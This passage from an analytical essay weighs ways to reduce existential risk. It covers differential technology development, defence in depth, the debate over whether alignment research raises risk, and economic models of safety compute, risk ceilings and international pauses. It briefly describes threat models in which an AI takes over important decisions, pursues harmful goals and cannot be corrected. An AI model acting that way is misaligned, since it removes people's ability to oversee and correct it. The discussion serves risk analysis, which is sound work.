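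risk removed = cumulative risk from the hazard × fraction of it that the project removes.

The table applies this rule to three of Ord's estimates, with invented figures for the fraction that 100 million dollars could remove.

| Project | Cumulative risk this century | Fraction removed | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | 0.105 | 0.1% | 0.000105 |
| Biosecurity | 0.034 | 0.5% | 0.00017 |
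| Asteroid search | 0.000001 | 50% | 0.0000005 |

Biosecurity comes first even though AI is the larger danger, because the same money removes a larger fraction of the biological risk than of the AI risk. The asteroid search comes last even though it halves the risk from asteroids. The rule favours specialist work on the largest hazards, such as virologists and engineers looking for ways to stop pathogens spreading, and alignment researchers trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The fractions are the weak point, because few people could say whether an alignment project removes 0.1 or 1 percent of the risk from AI, and at 1 percent it would easily come first.

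A trajectory-based assessor also considers projects that belong to no single row, such as delaying one technology, bringing another forward or building the institutions that will govern both. Suppose a dangerous technology adds r a year to the hazard rate until a protective technology cancels it. Then

cumulative risk = r × (years between the arrival of the danger and the arrival of the protection).

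If the danger arrives in year 10, the protection arrives in year 25, and the annual risk r between them is 0.4 percent, the cumulative risk is about 6 percent. Bringing the protection forward by five years or delaying the danger by five years lowers this by about 2 percentage points. Bringing both forward by five years leaves the risk unchanged. Doubling the speed of all progress from now on would halve the gap to 7.5 years and the risk to about 3 percent, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for faster progress.

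This calculation applies only to state risk. If the danger comes from the first use of a technology, protection that arrives five years after that use is no better than protection fifteen years after it, so a project helps only if it means the protection arrives first.

### Differential technology development

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He applied the idea to AI in 2014. The strategy doesn't require permanent bans, because people may be able to influence the order in which technologies are invented even if they eventually invent everything that is possible.

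Later versions differ in emphasis. Ord thinks preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, so he stresses speeding up protection relative to it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea to "differential intellectual progress", meaning that wisdom and the understanding of risk should grow faster than technological power. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version d/acc and favours defences that don't concentrate power in a few hands. Nielsen uses "coceleration" to mean advancing safety along with capability. He says he can't see a complete route to success for any of these strategies, though he sees many small steps that would help.

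Christiano gives a reason to care more about direction than speed. Physical limits must eventually stop growth, so how fast people reach those limits matters less over the very long run.

The main objection to trying to speed up protective technologies is that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will protect people. If deep knowledge is always dual-use, as Nielsen argues, a funder who tries to speed up protection may speed up the danger as well. But a funder can do more good than harm on average without being certain. If a mistaken choice does as much harm as a correct one does good, the funder has to be right more than half the time, and this threshold rises to 80 percent if mistakes do four times as much harm.

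The uses of a finished product are also easier to predict than those of basic research. An air filter has few destructive uses, but basic virology can help attackers as well as doctors. Differential technology development is therefore a better guide to spending on ventilation or vaccine factories than to deciding which branch of biology to slow down. This limits its usefulness, because the most dangerous technologies may well come from basic research.

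### Defence in depth

A funder needs less foresight to follow a plan called defence in depth. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), classify extinction risks by how a catastrophe starts, how it reaches a global scale and how it reaches everyone. There is a layer of defence at each stage. People can prevent the catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough for some of them to survive it. The chance of extinction is

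P(prevention fails) × P(response fails, if prevention has) × P(resilience fails, if both have).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineered pandemic has a 20 percent chance of getting past prevention, then a 10 percent chance of getting past response, and then a 1 percent chance of getting past resilience. The chance of extinction is 0.02 percent. Halving the chance that resilience fails, from 1 to 0.5 percent, lowers the total by as much as halving the chance that prevention fails, from 20 to 10 percent. The forum article *Defense in depth* explains that the reduction in extinction risk depends on the proportional change in a layer's chance of failure, regardless of the change's absolute size.

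Diminishing returns give funders a reason to spread their money across the three layers of defence. Suppose the first million dollars spent on any layer halves its chance of failure, the second million cuts the remaining chance by a quarter, and the third cuts it by a further tenth. Spending all three million on one layer removes 66 percent of the total risk, while spending one million on each removes 87.5 percent.

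The best split also depends on what the funder wants to prevent. Better prevention reduces the risk of local disasters and global catastrophes as well as extinction. Better resilience at the last stage makes extinction less likely but does not make global catastrophes less frequent. Someone who mainly wants to save lives in the next few decades should therefore put more into prevention than someone who cares only about extinction.

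The calculation assumes that strengthening one layer leaves the others unchanged. A major war could weaken all three at once. An AI system far more capable than its opponents could look for a way past each of them, so defence in depth suits pandemics much better than it suits loss of control over AI.

No single kind of resilience works against every hazard. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, found none that was resilient to them all. Australia did well against the widest range, but even it would need continued trade and international cooperation. Isolation, food self-sufficiency, good governance and decentralization help against several hazards, but many of these qualities conflict. For example, an isolated island can keep out a disease more easily but may struggle to import spare parts after a solar storm. So even a funder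 who wants general protection needs to know something about each hazard.

### Does alignment research raise the risk?

AI has the highest risk estimate in Ord's table, so alignment research looks like an obvious priority in a hazard-based assessment. Nielsen, however, argues that much of this research has probably made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. Each of his four premises is open to dispute.

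Nielsen starts from the claim that the main danger is the power AI gives people, whoever controls it. If AI can find cheap ways to cause mass destruction, an obedient system in the wrong hands is as dangerous as a disobedient one. Defenders of alignment research reply that a disobedient system might not need a new weapon, because if AI already ran the power grid, factories and food supply, it could deprive people of what they need to live. Nielsen doesn't deny this, but he regards alignment as one part of making AI safe. He compares people who treat it as the whole task to a swimmer who trains only for stronger arms, which help up to a point.

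His next premise is that alignment research helps companies sell AI. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and this training made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence. But companies had a strong incentive to make chatbots polite and might soon have found another method, so Christiano's work may have brought the race forward by only a short time. An alignment researcher who starts now probably affects the race's speed less, because investors are already spending so much.

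Nielsen also argues that alignment is unstable. A developer who wants AI to understand the world as deeply as possible has a clear target, but people disagree about what AI should refuse to do, and their views change. Armies, criminals and idealists who dislike restrictions will adapt the same techniques to their own purposes. One reply is that developers could align a powerful system to avoid inventing anything that institutions can't handle, and then use it to defend against less careful rivals. This works best if a single system becomes dominant. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes points out that in such a world, alignment is the goal. Nielsen finds this case complicated because he thinks the focus on alignment has probably made a dominant system less likely to emerge, but likely to arrive sooner if it does.

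Finally, he argues that the market will supply alignment anyway, so one more researcher would do more good working on governance, a slowdown or defences outside the AI companies. The market probably will supply alignment research that improves products, but a company has less reason to pay for a test that might reveal a model's hidden goals and delay its release. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, which gives little reason to think the market supplies enough of every kind of safety research.

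Settling the dispute requires knowing whether alignment work removes more risk than it adds by bringing dangerous abilities forward ahead of the defences against them. Suppose a hypothetical alignment programme removes a tenth of the cumulative risk in Ord's AI entry, or 0.0105, but brings dangerous abilities forward while defences arrive on their original date. If those abilities add 0.5 percent a year to the hazard rate, bringing them forward by one year adds 0.005 to the cumulative risk, and the programme is still worthwhile. Bringing them forward by three years adds 0.015, and the programme does more harm than good. If the defences arrive equally early, the earlier arrival adds no risk.

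A hazard-based assessor could easily count the benefit of alignment research but miss the harm, because the harm may come under a different hazard, such as engineered pandemics. Nielsen doesn't estimate how much alignment research speeds up AI. His argument is more convincing against techniques that make AI easier to sell than against research that could show a system is too dangerous to release.

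### A hazard on a technology path

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan combines the two approaches. The model has a single hazard, an irreversible loss of control over AI, and a technology path from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. A company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Left alone, it devotes 50 percent to stronger models, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers.

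The hazard rate in any month is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

State hazard is the monthly rate of state risk, the risk from using a model that already exists. Step hazard is the monthly rate of transition risk, the risk from training a more capable model whose behaviour is still unknown. Step hazard grows in proportion to the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which consists of methods for aligning, inspecting and testing models. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards at every later level.

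The AI Futures Project judges that at full speed the company would complete the path in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the cumulative risk comes in the last three months.

A regulator wants to promise to keep the hazard rate at or below 0.0492 a month, which means at most a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe in any month. It also wants to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

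Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. S therefore has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month at the productivity that Gan assumes. The company then needs at least

4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months

of safety research. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive, no policy could keep both promises.

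Gan proposes that the company do only safety research for 12 months and then return to its original path. Its computing power quadruples during those months, so it can then develop stronger models at the original pace with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50, and put the rest into safety. The company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

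If the regulator can rule out low productivity, a shorter period of learning is enough, and customers lose less.

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out (assumed value = 1) | Can a policy keep both promises? | Cost to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

The result depends above all on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan estimates it from another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that requiring safety cases would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He represents that policy as a 12-month pause and solves for the productivity that would give 40 percent. By this calculation, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so a year removes about 64 percent. The fall from 75 to 8 percent therefore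 results mostly from assuming that safety research works well.

Slowing down can make catastrophe more likely if it achieves nothing. One rule in the model reserves so much computing power for customers and safety that only 7.7 percent is left for research on stronger AI models. If the safety research is useless, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level. Even then, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance by 4.7 points, because the company would resume with more computing power and pass through the most dangerous levels faster. That benefit could disappear if step hazard grew more than proportionally with speed.

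The policy of learning first also requires that what researchers learn from weak models still applies to strong ones. If half of that knowledge no longer applies, the policy can fail even when researchers are as productive as assumed.

A monthly ceiling on risk can still allow a high cumulative risk. A company that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policy results in an 8 percent chance because the company stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator who cares about survival should also limit cumulative risk.

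Measuring how much safety research reduces risk could be as useful as doing more of it. In the model, if evidence raised the lowest plausible productivity from 0.69 to 1, the cost to customers would fall from 13 to 4.1 percent, even if nobody invented a new safety technique.

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same framework to study differential technology development within one company. Gan finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. But safety work can also advance capability, as Nielsen objects, and Gan finds that rules chosen in advance perform worse when it does.

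### Several ways for AI to fail

Growiec and Prettner cover more kinds of failure but leave out most of the path. They ask what could go wrong once AI has taken over the world's important decisions, and describe five possibilities:

- the AI doesn't value people and uses the resources they need for something else;
- its goal leaves out something essential, such as fresh water;
- its goal includes something lethal, such as a deadly microbe that is useful for producing energy;
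- side effects of rapid growth build up and the AI fails to correct them;
- the AI stops working after people have come to depend on it.

They write the probability of catastrophe, often called p(doom), as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The chance that its goals are wrong from the start is p₃. If its goals are right at first, p₄ is the chance that nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be wrong.

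If all four probabilities are 50 percent, p(doom) is 12.5 + 6.25, or about 19 percent. Perfect alignment at the start would lower it only to 12.5 percent, because more AI systems would survive to fail later. Halving the chance of a takeover would lower it to 9.4 percent, because every failure in the model begins with a takeover. On these numbers, keeping people in charge of important decisions deserves at least as much attention as alignment. They are only illustrative, and Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the four separate probabilities.

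They then ask how much risk a planner should accept to raise economic growth from 1.75 percent a year to 30 percent. They use the same kind of utility function as Trammell and Aschenbrenner, where γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table uses a discount rate of 3 percent a year.

| γ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% |
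| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

A planner who accepted Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI would refuse to build it if γ were 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner prefer, but would build it if γ were 1. The decision therefore depends on γ, and the estimates of γ don't come from choices about extinction.

Even with γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. The 87.5 percent figure applies to an economy growing by 30 percent a year, which makes it less extreme than it sounds. Consumption would grow eightfold in about seven years, so the remaining eighth would then equal what people had at the start.

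A more serious problem is that willingness to pay for safety doesn't show that spending would reduce risk. The right budget depends on how much risk each extra dollar removes, the same unknown that determines the result in Gan's model. It is much easier to argue that the world should spend more than it did in 2020. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 50 million dollars went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI that year, compared with billions for making AI more capable.

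### Where the priorities agree and conflict

| Work | Hazard-based view | Trajectory-based view |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air, faster vaccine production | Reduces pandemic risk | Puts protection in place before biotechnology becomes more dangerous |
| Measuring the effect of safety research | Improves estimates of what alignment work achieves | Shows whether slowing AI would help |
| Emergency food supplies | Adds a little to several rows | Helps at every technology level |
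| Alignment methods that make AI easier to sell | Reduce the risk from AI | May bring dangerous abilities forward |
| Asteroid deflection | Reduces a very small natural risk | Could create a new weapon |
| A general slowdown | Delays the hazards that new technology creates | May prolong exposure to existing ones |

The first three kinds of work are good choices on either approach. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a broader reason why the two approaches' priorities overlap. It is unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could cause extinction, but a civilization that deals well with them will have more resources, better foresight and more practice at cooperating when it faces a threat that could. A funder who doubts that pandemics can cause extinction therefore still has a reason to fund work on them.

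The two approaches conflict most over whether to slow AI development. Someone who studies only AI would see the benefit of giving safety researchers another ten years. In Ord's table, everything other than AI adds 0.092 to cumulative risk over the century, or about 0.009 in ten years. If well-aligned AI would end those other risks, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts AI's 0.105 risk by more than about 9 percent. If AI wouldn't end them, people would face them with or without the delay, and even a small reduction in AI risk could justify the wait. A slowdown in all technology would have to reduce risk more, because it would also delay vaccines and other protection.

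The effect of slowing down also depends on who does it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind. The rival gets about four fifths of its initial progress from what the leader has already discovered. If the leader alone adopts a monthly risk ceiling, the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe falls, but the worldwide chance rises, because the ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when the rival can draw level at a dangerous stage. An assessor who looked only at the leader's companies would miss this rise and count the ceiling as a success.

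A joint pause avoids that problem, but it becomes harder to enforce over time. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumes development can reach the level where the pause began sooner. In Gan's example, this takes the rival 12 months at the start of the pause and less than six after two years. The other side has to detect the cheating and respond within that time. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Verified safety research on both sides extends that limit to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. The pause in Plan A would last five years, so on these assumptions it would need far cheaper ways to detect cheating.
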